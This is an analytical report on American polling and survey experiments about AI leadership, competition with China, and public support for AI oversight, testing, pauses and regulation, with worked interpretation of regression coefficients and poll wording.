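People who believe their country is ahead in AI may still be dissatisfied. In the same American sample in which 51% put the United States in front, only 31% expected AI to make society better, while 40% expected it to make society worse. Dahlkamp reports that two years earlier the optimists had been slightly ahead, at 39% to 34%. At least 20% of this year's sample must have thought the United States was ahead without expecting AI to make society better. They may take little pride in the lead, and some may welcome restrictions.

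### Whom would people trust to run advanced AI?

The wish to lead could still affect whom people will accept as an overseer. Sargent and colleagues examined this with the RAND survey, which asked respondents whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above".

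The multinational arrangements in the paper include an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate. This body would keep a register of approved operators and inspect their facilities. The arrangements also include a jointly funded laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics centre.

"None of the above" was the most popular single answer. Among people who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two kinds of partnership. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as no opinion, which may be what many people meant, but it could equally express distrust of everyone on the list. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, and more feared that rules wouldn't go far enough (41%) than that they would go too far (27%). Someone with those views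 could, without contradiction, give oversight a 10 and reject every option for who should provide it.

To find out who preferred which option, Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit, a statistical model for choices among several options that have no natural order. One option serves as the baseline, here "none of the above". For each of the other six, the model estimates how a person's characteristics affect the odds of choosing it rather than the baseline:

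ln(P(option) ÷ P(none of the above)) = constant + coefficient × rating + …

P is the probability of a choice and ln is the natural logarithm, so the left-hand side is the log-odds. The model includes each person's ratings of American leadership, concern about China and the importance of monitoring, as well as sex, generation and household income. Each coefficient therefore compares people who are alike in the other respects. The table gives the coefficients for the three ratings, with an asterisk marking those that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

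| Option, compared with "none of the above" | Importance of US leadership | Concern about Chinese leadership | Importance of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 0.162* | −0.046 | 0.208* |
| Public-private partnership | 0.250* | 0.044 | 0.023 |
| US government | 0.231* | 0.135* | 0.111* |
| Private firms | 0.172* | 0.108* | −0.097* |
| Foreign government | 0.242* | 0.113 | −0.369* |
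| No oversight necessary | 0.267* | 0.000 | −0.314* |

When the importance a person places on American leadership rises by one point, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rise by 18% (the log-odds coefficient is 0.162, and e^0.162 is about 1.18). The odds rise by 26% for the US government (coefficient 0.231) and by 31% for "no oversight necessary" (coefficient 0.267).

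Subtracting one coefficient from another compares two options directly. For a multinational partnership against the US government, 0.162 − 0.231 = −0.069, so each extra point lowers the odds of choosing the partnership over the government by about 7%. Over the whole scale from 0 to 10, the odds are halved. A stronger wish to lead makes people more likely to choose any of the six options over the baseline, but the multinational partnership has the lowest leadership coefficient, so its odds fall relative to the other five. The shift towards private firms is tiny (0.010 per point).

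Oddly, people who place more value on American leadership are also more likely to choose a foreign government over "none of the above". One explanation is that the leadership rating partly reflects interest in AI. RAND found that people familiar with AI rate leadership higher, and they may also be readier to name somebody to run it. The model doesn't adjust for familiarity, so this could explain why all six coefficients are positive. Sargent and colleagues likewise say that people who value leadership highly were more likely to express a preference.

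### What the coefficients mean for one voter

A change in odds can sound dramatic even when hardly anyone chooses the option, so the table converts the published coefficients into probabilities for an example person. She is a Generation X woman (born 1965–1979) with a household income between $50,000 and $99,999, who rates monitoring at 8. The table shows her predicted choices when her ratings of American leadership and concern about China are 5 or 10.

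| Predicted choice | Leadership 5, China 5 | Leadership 10, China 5 | Leadership 5, China 10 | Leadership 10, China 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 37% | 18% | 34% | 16% |
| Multinational partnership | 38% | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| Public-private partnership | 13% | 23% | 16% | 26% |
| US government | 7% | 11% | 13% | 19% |
| Private firms | 5% | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| Foreign government or no oversight | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

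When the wish to lead rises from 5 to 10 and everything else stays the same, support for the multinational partnership rises slightly, from 38% to 42%. The partnership loses some support to the other named options but gains more from the sharp fall in "none of the above". "No oversight necessary" has the largest leadership coefficient, but its support remains negligible because so few people with the same other characteristics choose it when the wish to lead is at 5.

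Concern about China has a different effect from the wish to lead. When concern rises from 5 to 10 and the wish to lead stays at 5, the share choosing the multinational partnership drops from 38% to 28%, while the share choosing the US government nearly doubles. Each extra point of concern adds 0.135 to the log-odds for the US government and subtracts 0.046 from those for the partnership, a difference of 0.181. From one end of the scale to the other, the odds of choosing the government over the partnership grow about sixfold, compared with twofold for the wish to lead. Concern about China makes no difference to the odds of choosing "no oversight necessary" over the baseline (coefficient 0.000).

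Even with both ratings at 10, the woman in the example is more likely to choose a multinational partnership (30%) than the US government (19%). In her case, Sargent and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they suggest that Americans may not accept governance by non-American institutions until tensions with China ease. But the order depends heavily on who is answering. For a Generation Z woman in the lowest income band with the same three ratings, the coefficients imply 33% for the government and 11% for the partnership.

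Sargent and colleagues don't report whether the differences between options are statistically significant. The asterisks mean only that a coefficient differs from zero, so the rating affects the choice between that option and "none of the above". For the wish to lead, both 0.162 and 0.231 differ significantly from zero, but they may not differ reliably from each other. Testing this would require the uncertainty of the gap between them, which is 0.069. The gap for concern about China is more than twice as large, at 0.181, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

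Another problem is that the model leaves out party, although Pew found a 20-point difference between Republicans and Democrats in how much they value leading. In spring 2025 the president was a Republican, which may have made Republicans trust the federal government more and international bodies less. Partisanship could therefore explain part of the apparent effect of wanting to lead, or of worrying about China.

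### Do the two wishes go together?

At least half of RAND's respondents rated both leadership and oversight at 6 or higher, so the two views certainly coexist. It is harder to say whether one encourages the other. If the two ratings were unrelated, about 56% of people would have rated both highly (72% of 78%). The true figure is between 50% and 72%, but Sargent and colleagues don't publish it or the correlation between the ratings. People who want their country to lead could therefore be slightly less supportive of oversight than everyone else, or much more supportive.

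The regression can't settle whether wanting to lead makes people reject oversight, because it holds constant how important they consider monitoring. If a strong wish to lead made people care less about monitoring, which in turn made them more likely to say that no oversight was necessary, the regression would attribute that effect to the monitoring rating, not to the wish to lead. It does show how people who value oversight equally, but value leadership differently, choose among possible overseers.

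Sargent and colleagues also write that wanting more monitoring goes with more support for multinational governance, even among people who see AI as a national competition. The table is weak evidence for this because the model estimates a single monitoring coefficient for all respondents (0.208 for the multinational option), which treats the effect as the same whether or not they care about the race. Testing the claim would require an interaction term, which lets the effect of one rating vary with another.

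The questions also don't directly measure willingness to accept safety restrictions. Someone who wants private firms to "manage and operate" AI may still want the government to license them, so answering "private firms" doesn't imply opposition to regulation. The question about monitoring mentioned no drawbacks, such as a delay or a pause, and it gave the US government and a non-profit organisation as examples of possible overseers.

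Support for oversight in general has remained high in more recent polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Flanders-China's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* quotes Public First as finding majority support even for a pause in nearly every country it polled.

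People agree much less about restricting AI when a poll mentions the tradeoffs. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63% of respondents to a Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split over whether slowing down was acceptable if it might mean falling behind.

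## What do Americans choose when safety rules might cost the lead over China?

Most Americans choose safety over speed when asked to pick one, but that majority can disappear when safety means falling behind. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). But respondents to Politico's September 2026 poll were split over slowing down, Goddard reports.

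### The polls side by side

Pollsters have described the downside of prioritising safety in several ways. Two 2025 polls, one by Gallup and one by Axios and Harris, mentioned slower progress but no rival. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* covers the Gallup poll, and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* covers the other. The polls behind Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) and Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* named China. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises a survey by AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, in which people rated several goals separately.

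| Poll and sponsor | Dates and sample | Choice | Possible cost of safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall for Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 2025; US adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security, or develop AI as fast as possible | Slower development | 80% rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
| The Daily Beast on Axios Harris | 2025; US public | Get AI right, or advance rapidly and risk mistakes | Slower progress | 77% get it right, 23% advance rapidly |
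| Balara for Fox News | 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | Staying ahead (implied) | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Napolitan News Service | 9–10 March 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Which is the bigger risk: limited regulation or strict regulation? | Countries like China might become the world leader | 43% limited, 33% strict, 23% not sure |
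| Swartz for Change Research | 3–7 April 2026; 2,702 registered voters | Stricter AI rules, or not | Potentially giving up the lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Goddard on the Politico poll | September 2026; Americans | Is slowing down to reduce the danger from AI acceptable? | Potentially falling behind | Split |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026; 1,202 adults | Support or oppose independent safety standards for AI companies | Slower development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
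| Labow for AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | Separate ratings of several goals | None | About 80% rate human control highly, just under half rate competing with China highly |

The AP-NORC figures show which goals Americans care about most, but they don't measure a trade-off, because a person could call every goal very important. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about half rated promoting innovation as extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. The share for China is close to the 43% who told Pew Research Center in June that leading in AI was extremely or very important to them.

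Quinnipiac also asked about safety and China separately. In Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 81% of respondents thought safety should come before innovation and 69% agreed that it is important to stay ahead of China. At least 50% must have said both, so at least 72% of those who want to stay ahead of China also put safety before innovation. However, Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how they would rank safety against beating China, since innovation and beating China are different goals.

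### How a four-to-one majority becomes a narrow lead

Fox News and Napolitan surveyed registered voters three months apart, and both mentioned countries like China. Voters favored safety by about 60 percentage points in the Fox poll but by only 10 in Napolitan's.

One reason is that Napolitan offered "not sure" as an answer and 23% took it, whereas Fox's two answers account for nearly everyone. Suppose Napolitan's undecided voters had been forced to choose, and had divided in the same way as the others. The share worried more about limited regulation would then be:

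43 ÷ (43 + 33) ≈ 57%

Even if every undecided voter had joined that side, its share would have risen from 43% to only 66%, about 14 points short of the 80% in the Fox poll. The "not sure" option therefore explains at most 23 of the 37 points between the two results, and more likely about 14.

Much of the rest probably comes from how the pollsters described safety. Fox's respondents could choose a "careful" approach that managed risks to the United States without accepting that the country would lose its lead, and few people oppose being careful. Napolitan's respondents had to consider "strict government regulations" that might put China in front. A voter who wants companies to take care may still dislike strict regulation, or doubt that the government would regulate well. Napolitan also asked which course was riskier rather than which one people preferred. The methods differed too. Fox reached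 about three quarters of its sample by telephone, while Napolitan surveyed everyone online.

A similar difference may explain why Change Research found a majority for stricter rules while Politico found a split, although both polls mentioned a possible loss of the lead. People can support stricter rules while believing they wouldn't delay American companies much, but Politico's respondents had to say whether the delay itself was acceptable. In the same month, 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated (30%) or slow down (47%). Support for slowing down seems to fall when people have to consider what another country might do in the meantime.

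All of these polls described losing the lead as something that "might" or "potentially" would happen, so a respondent could choose safety and still expect the United States to win. Change Research came closest to presenting a definite tradeoff in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that made American companies less competitive globally. A majority still wanted the rules. But companies can become less competitive without their country losing first place, so the result doesn't show how many people would knowingly let China lead.

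### Does naming China matter?

Mentioning China doesn't always reduce support for caution. The careful option got about as much support in the Fox poll, which mentioned China, as in the Axios Harris poll, which didn't. But mentioning China may change who supports caution.

In May 2026 Fox News asked voters whether AI regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that protection won by 80% to 19%, almost the same margin as in December, when the alternative was staying ahead of China. But 88% of voters aged 65 and over chose protection in May, compared with 66% of those under 30, whereas in December the younger group had been more cautious. This reversal fits Pew's finding that older Americans care much more about leading in AI, since they favour protection over innovation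 in general but are more reluctant to risk the lead. The two Fox questions differed in other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive. The randomised experiments in the next section better isolate the effect of a single phrase.

Wanting to keep the lead can even be a reason to support restrictions. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for more cautious AI development, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between two goals for AI policy. According to its *AI Toplines* (2026), 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers freedom to innovate. Respondents also supported controls on exports of AI to China and other adversaries by 64% to 16%, although they were told that the controls could hurt American companies' competitiveness.

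In the institute's June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans, reported by TIME, half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and tough testing that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Only 23% wanted the United States to build such a system as fast as possible to outpace China. Appealing to America's position can therefore raise or lower support for a restriction, depending on the restriction's purpose.

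All these questions concern a rival or a strategic advantage, so none of them measures national pride in AI.

### Sponsors with a stake

Several of the organisations that commission these polls want AI rules, and they choose the wording of the questions. In the institute's 2024 poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the careful option included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone worried about China could choose it for that reason alone.

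*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens. More respondents supported AI safeguards and copyright protection than agreed that America should lead China in technology. The campaign called the subject "a vote-moving issue", but it is a lobbying group and has an interest in politicians believing that.

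Still, sponsors' interests can't explain most of the support for safety. Fox News has no obvious reason to want its viewers to favour AI regulation. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that promotes American competitiveness in technology, so if anything it would have preferred the opposite result. In their poll, 80% favoured keeping safety rules and 9% favoured speed, even though 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

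### Testing, pauses and bans

Large majorities support most of the specific restrictions covered in polls, but few of these polls mention foreign competition. The next table compares the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey with Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey of 1,509 adults in July and August 2025.

| Restriction | Source | For | Against | Foreign competition mentioned? |
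|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests required before release | AI Policy Institute | 71% | 13% | No |
| Government safety review, instead of helping companies develop AI quickly | AI Policy Institute | 69% | 19% | Yes, "foreign competitors" |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | AI Policy Institute | 55% | 26% | Yes, China |
| Temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | Verasight | 67% | 16% | No |
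| Temporary ban on more powerful systems, instead of no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 63% | 17% | No |
| The same ban, instead of required safeguards | AI Policy Institute | 21% | 66% | No |

Testing before release has the most consistent support. Among the institute's respondents, 71% supported a testing law after reading that opponents thought it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for a progressive advocacy group, found that 76% said companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, and 12% disagreed. Gallup's respondents preferred independent experts as testers (72%) to the government (48%) or the companies themselves (37%).

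Support for testing doesn't necessarily mean support for licensing, because a licensing agency can refuse permission, while a company that has to submit its model for testing might be free to release it whatever the result. The institute came closer to asking about licensing when it described a review similar to the one for new medicines. Voters preferred this by 68% to 20% over a system in which companies test their own models and the government steps in mainly after something goes wrong. But the wording didn't include a power for officials to block a model permanently.

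Pauses are also popular when the alternative is doing nothing. Verasight found 67% support, and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that just under two thirds of 2,000 adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until its safety is proven. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023, published the Bryson Gillette survey. Nearly three quarters of the same adults also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many of them evidently supported both.

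Many supporters of a pause might accept a slowdown instead. When Quinnipiac let people choose between stopping and slowing down, only 30% chose to stop. The poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports that more than half of respondents in a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll said slowing down would be good.

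The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters two questions about a ban on more powerful AI, and support depended heavily on the alternative. The ban, described in almost identical words both times, would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's until research shows that they would be safe, so it is effectively a pause. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% chose it over required safeguards. At least 42% of voters therefore preferred the ban to no regulation but didn't choose it over safeguards.

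AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% as mainly a rejection of unregulated AI. That seems right, but the second question may understate support for a ban. It offered safeguards that would prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, and there is little reason to choose a ban over rules that are certain to work. Respondents who doubted that such safeguards exist had no way to say so.

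People are more willing to limit AI that would surpass humans. In the institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them. Some of them may have agreed because people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. When Bryson Gillette instead offered several positions to choose from, 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after someone has confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe. That figure includes the 30% who said never.

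Some 59% of the same respondents called competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Since 64% opposed developing it under current conditions, at least 23% must have held both views (59 + 64 − 100). Among the quarter or so who knew most about what AI can already do, 65% accepted the competition argument and 72% opposed development, so the overlap was at least 37%. These people may think competition is a good reason to build superhuman AI, but not a sufficient one. Bryson Gillette didn't ask whether they would keep the safety condition if it meant another country built it first.

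### Which of these results would survive a mention of China?

Safety testing would probably keep majority support even if it might cost the lead over China. In one AI Policy Institute question, respondents first read an argument that the government should help American companies stay ahead of foreign competitors, and they still favored safety review by 69% to 19%. But the question's introduction also mentioned national security risks from untested AI, which may have offset the appeal to competition. More general rules kept a majority in Change Research's poll and a plurality in Napolitan's, both of which named China.

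International standards were less popular. The institute's respondents read that agreements could slow progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Of those respondents, 55% supported the standards and 26% opposed them, the lowest support and highest opposition among the eight policies in the survey with a support-or-oppose question. Concern about China may not fully explain this result, because respondents also read in the same sentence that foreign governments might gain influence over American companies. Fox News found voters more evenly divided in May, with 51% wanting to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49% wanting to act independently.

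No poll has tested support for Verasight's pause or the institute's ban against the risk of losing the lead to China. Politico's question about slowing down comes closest, and its divided responses suggest that two-thirds support for a pause would shrink considerably if people thought China would carry on. People might react differently to a pause that China had also agreed to, but none of these polls asked about one.

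### When Republicans and Democrats disagree

The parties barely differ on testing. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported a law requiring safety tests before release. ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, found that 71% of 750 Republican voters wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary tests, and 12% wanted no testing standards. When ARI asked them to choose between quotations from two members of Trump's team, 71% chose a promise by Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, to make sure that things stay safe, and 12% chose David Sacks's "We've got to let the private sector cook".

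The parties differ more on the pace of development. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly. The AI Policy Institute's report calls partisan differences "negligible" and says the widest gap in the study was 11 points, on export controls. But its detailed results include a 17-point gap. When the alternative was no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban on more powerful systems.

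Democrats and Republicans also disagree about working with other countries. About 6 in 10 Democrats told Fox News that the United States should coordinate with others on AI, while about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. Gallup found that 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries.

This pattern fits the previous section's finding that Republicans place more importance on leading. They can support a safety test without giving up the country's lead, while a ban would put it at greater risk. But in at least one poll, by Napolitan, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think limited regulation was a bigger risk than strict rules that might help China (48% to 42%). The sample probably included only a few hundred voters from each party, so the six-point difference could easily be due to chance.

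Trump's opposition to AI rules could also gradually turn his voters against them. Goddard reports that these voters were particularly likely to prioritise the lead over China in Politico's poll. Change Research's polls may show the start of such a shift. In March 2025, majorities in every party group wanted stricter rules, but Swartz says of the April 2026 poll only that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. The wording may explain the difference, since only the later question mentioned losing the lead to China. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, still finds the lack of polarisation on AI striking, given how divided the parties are on almost everything else.

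### Would this support last through an election?

Sceptics argue that people give nothing up by telling a pollster that AI companies should slow down, and that most have other priorities when they vote. In a July 2026 poll of voters for the news outlet Puck (2026), 2% named AI as the most important issue facing the country and another 2% put it second. Twice as many named crime as one of their top two issues. A voter with a mild preference for AI safety could easily back a candidate who opposes it but promises lower prices or a different immigration policy.

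Opponents of a rule would also campaign against it, and support might fall once people heard their arguments. A survey that the University of Maryland (2025) announced in August partly addresses this concern. Its Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefed respondents before asking for their views, telling them, for example, that some experts fear AI could become uncontrollable while others think these fears are exaggerated. Respondents found the argument that regulation could harm innovation fairly persuasive. Even so, majorities in both parties supported all five proposals for regulating AI domestically, as well as an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. But a balanced briefing differs from a campaign, in which people hear one side's message for months from politicians they trust.

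The 2026 midterm elections were a more realistic test. Before the vote, Claims Journal reported that many candidates from both parties were running against the expansion of AI. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. These results are some evidence that support for AI rules doesn't collapse under a well-funded attack, and weaker evidence that voters will reward politicians for supporting them.

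Candidates in the elections also said little about pauses. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), they talked mostly about job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. Voters can see these problems, whereas a pause would require them to give something up to prevent a danger that many find remote.

Opposition to data centres is the best example of public opinion on a restriction that people would experience directly. In September, 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March, even though Trump had argued that slowing construction would endanger the lead over China. Yet the AI Policy Institute found that this opposition, too, depended on the alternative. 57% of voters wanted to keep new data centres out of their community when the alternative was a data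 centre without AI rules, compared with 38% when the alternative was required safeguards on AI. A campaign against a pause might therefore do better by offering a milder safety rule than by warning about China.

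## Do experiments show that patriotic messages change what people will accept?

Experiments have not shown that patriotic messages make people less willing to accept AI safety restrictions. In the best-known test, a nationalist text changed opinions very little, but the researchers asked about military spending and cooperation with China, not about pauses or licensing. No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have tested whether people's support for regulation, a pause or a treaty changes after they read about their own country's AI achievements.

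### An arms race in four versions

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 through the polling company YouGov. Everyone first read that leading analysts saw the beginning of an "AI arms race", with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A control group of 510 people read nothing else. The other respondents each read one of three additional texts, which the survey software assigned at random:

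- The nationalist text (505 people) reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a White House security official compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project and warned that China was on course to get there first.
- The arms-race-risk text (493 people) warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they couldn't understand or control, and that accidents could escalate to nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's remark that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
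- The common-humanity text (492 people) opened with the same warning but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but thought that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

Respondents then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The table shows the weighted results from *Appendix B* of the report, with strong and moderate answers combined. Everyone else was neutral, didn't know or skipped the question.

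| Text | Invest in military AI: agree | Disagree | Cooperate with China: agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
| Arms-race risk | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | 15.2% |

People who read the nationalist case for more military spending supported both that spending and cooperation slightly less than the control group did, but neither difference was statistically significant. The only significant effect came from the text about the risk of an arms race, which lowered support for military investment.

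### What fell by 27%?

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the report chapter that covers this experiment, describes that effect as a 27% decrease in agreement. The share who agreed fell by only about 3 percentage points, from 49.4% to 46.1%, so the 27% figure does not mean that the text changed the minds of a quarter of the supporters.

The 27% is the fall in the average score. Zhang and Dafoe scored the answers from 2 for "strongly agree" to −2 for "strongly disagree", and gave people who answered "don't know" the average score of the whole sample, which was about 0.55. On that basis, the published percentages imply an average of 0.613 for the control group and 0.446 for those who read the arms-race-risk text:

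(0.613 − 0.446) ÷ 0.613 ≈ 27%

This percentage depends on the number the scale starts from. If Zhang and Dafoe had scored the same answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, a decrease of less than 5%. The drop itself is a clearer measure: 0.17 on a scale four points long. Much of the change was at the ends of the scale, as strong agreement fell from 23% to 18% and total disagreement rose from 14% to 20%.

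Even this effect is less certain than it looks, because three texts and two statements gave six chances to find a significant result. Ignoring the survey weights, the published figures imply that a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time in any one comparison. That meets the usual 5% standard, but not the stricter 0.8% standard (5% divided by six) that allows for six comparisons. Zhang and Dafoe applied this kind of correction to other parts of the survey (*Appendix C*).

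The common-humanity text is another reason for caution. It contained the same warning about catastrophic accidents but barely changed support for military investment. Musk's mention of a world war may explain the difference, or Hawking's more hopeful ending may have offset the warning.

### Why the nationalist text may have changed so little

The nationalist text appealed to fear of falling behind more than to pride. The only American success it mentioned was the atomic bomb, in a sentence about China doing something similar, and it included no American achievements in AI. We can therefore learn very little from the result about national pride in AI.

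The experiment may also understate the effect of fear. The control group had already read about an arms race with China, and the statement about military investment mentioned falling behind. Zhang and Dafoe were in effect testing whether a stronger message about the race changes the views of people who have just read a weaker one. A control group that had read nothing about China might have answered quite differently.

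The groups were also too small to detect modest effects reliably. With about 500 people in each, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 9 percentage points, but it could easily miss one of 4 or 5. On cooperation, people who read the nationalist text scored about 0.09 lower on average than the control group, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14 either way. The true effect could be zero or a fall of more than 0.2, which would be larger than the effect Zhang and Dafoe detected.

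The two statements also don't directly measure support for safety restrictions. The statement about cooperation comes closest, because it gave "common safety standards" as an example alongside joint work between American and Chinese laboratories, but a person could welcome joint research and still oppose a pause. Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so many Americans evidently saw no contradiction between arming against China and cooperating with it. Support for military AI therefore can't be treated as a measure of opposition to safety rules.

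Finally, the survey took place more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Americans have since heard a lot about AI and the race with China. A single text might have less effect on people who have already made up their minds, or more effect now that people care about the subject.

### People judge AI by where it comes from

Nationalist messages can change how people feel about AI systems, according to a more recent set of studies by Cheng. The first study examined social media discussions of a domestic hardware company under foreign sanctions, a well-known foreign AI system and a celebrated domestic one. Users described their country as a victim of sanctions when they discussed the foreign system, but emphasized breakthroughs and national pride when they discussed the domestic one.

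Cheng's second study was a pre-registered survey experiment, meaning he recorded his predictions and methods before collecting the data. Messages that presented foreign technology as a threat to the nation significantly lowered positive feelings towards the foreign AI system. In the third study, participants evaluated AI with identical performance, which Cheng attributed to either their own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. He concludes that people judge AI by its geopolitical identity as well as by what it can do.

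The neutral open-source label helps researchers distinguish pride from hostility to a rival. If Cheng had compared only a domestic model with a rival's, a preference for the domestic one could have come from either or both. With the open-source label, researchers can check separately whether people rate the domestic model above the neutral one and whether they rate the rival's model below it.

But Cheng measured feelings about AI systems, not support for rules. The messages in his second study were also about a threat, so its results are better evidence about fear and resentment than about pride.

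An experiment on competition law is more relevant to regulation. Antitrust laws, which aim to prevent monopolies, apply to some of the same technology companies that build advanced AI. Opponents of these laws also used the race argument long before AI became a political issue. In the 1980s, for example, Ronald Reagan cited competition from Japan when he called for deregulation.

Brutger and Pond, in *International economic relations and American support for antitrust policy*, found that Americans were especially concerned about laws that would put the country at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. After learning that regulators often use antitrust laws against foreign companies, highly nationalistic Americans became more supportive of strong laws, while those with low levels of nationalism became less supportive. Brutger and Pond suggest that less nationalistic Americans may dislike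 biased enforcement or worry that other countries will retaliate. Nationalists may likewise judge an AI licensing law by whether they expect it to restrict mainly Chinese models or American ones.

Brutger and Pond could randomly assign what people read, but not how nationalistic they were, so age, party or some other difference could explain the opposite reactions. The experiment is good evidence that people's support for a domestic rule depends on how they think it affects foreign rivals, but weaker evidence that nationalism is why they reacted differently.

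### Good news about AI, without the flag

People may also become less supportive of regulation after reading good news about AI that has nothing to do with their country. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested this by dividing 2,142 Americans into a control group and four groups that each read a short text.

Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with other policies. The other two read that AI's electricity use could rival that of whole countries. Within each pair, one text cited a scientist and the other a news article, but the choice of source made little difference to the results.

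Participants then rated whether AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation, on a scale from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 41.7. The table shows how much the texts changed this average, the average belief that AI would be good for the environment, and average support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling.

| Outcome | Effect of good news | Effect of bad news |
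|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Brodeur and colleagues list lower support for regulation among the effects of good news, but the evidence for this is thin. Support fell by 4.2 points, and a fall at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if the texts had no effect, which misses the usual 5% standard. The version that cited a news article met the standard, with a fall of 6.0 points. But singling out the more successful of two versions exaggerates the evidence, especially when the source of the news generally made no difference.

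The effect was small. Average support for stricter regulation would still have been about 37 after good news, well on the supportive side of the scale. Both kinds of news changed beliefs about AI's environmental impact about five times as much as they changed support for regulation. A text about a national triumph in AI might therefore raise people's opinion of AI considerably and still leave most of them in favour of safety rules.

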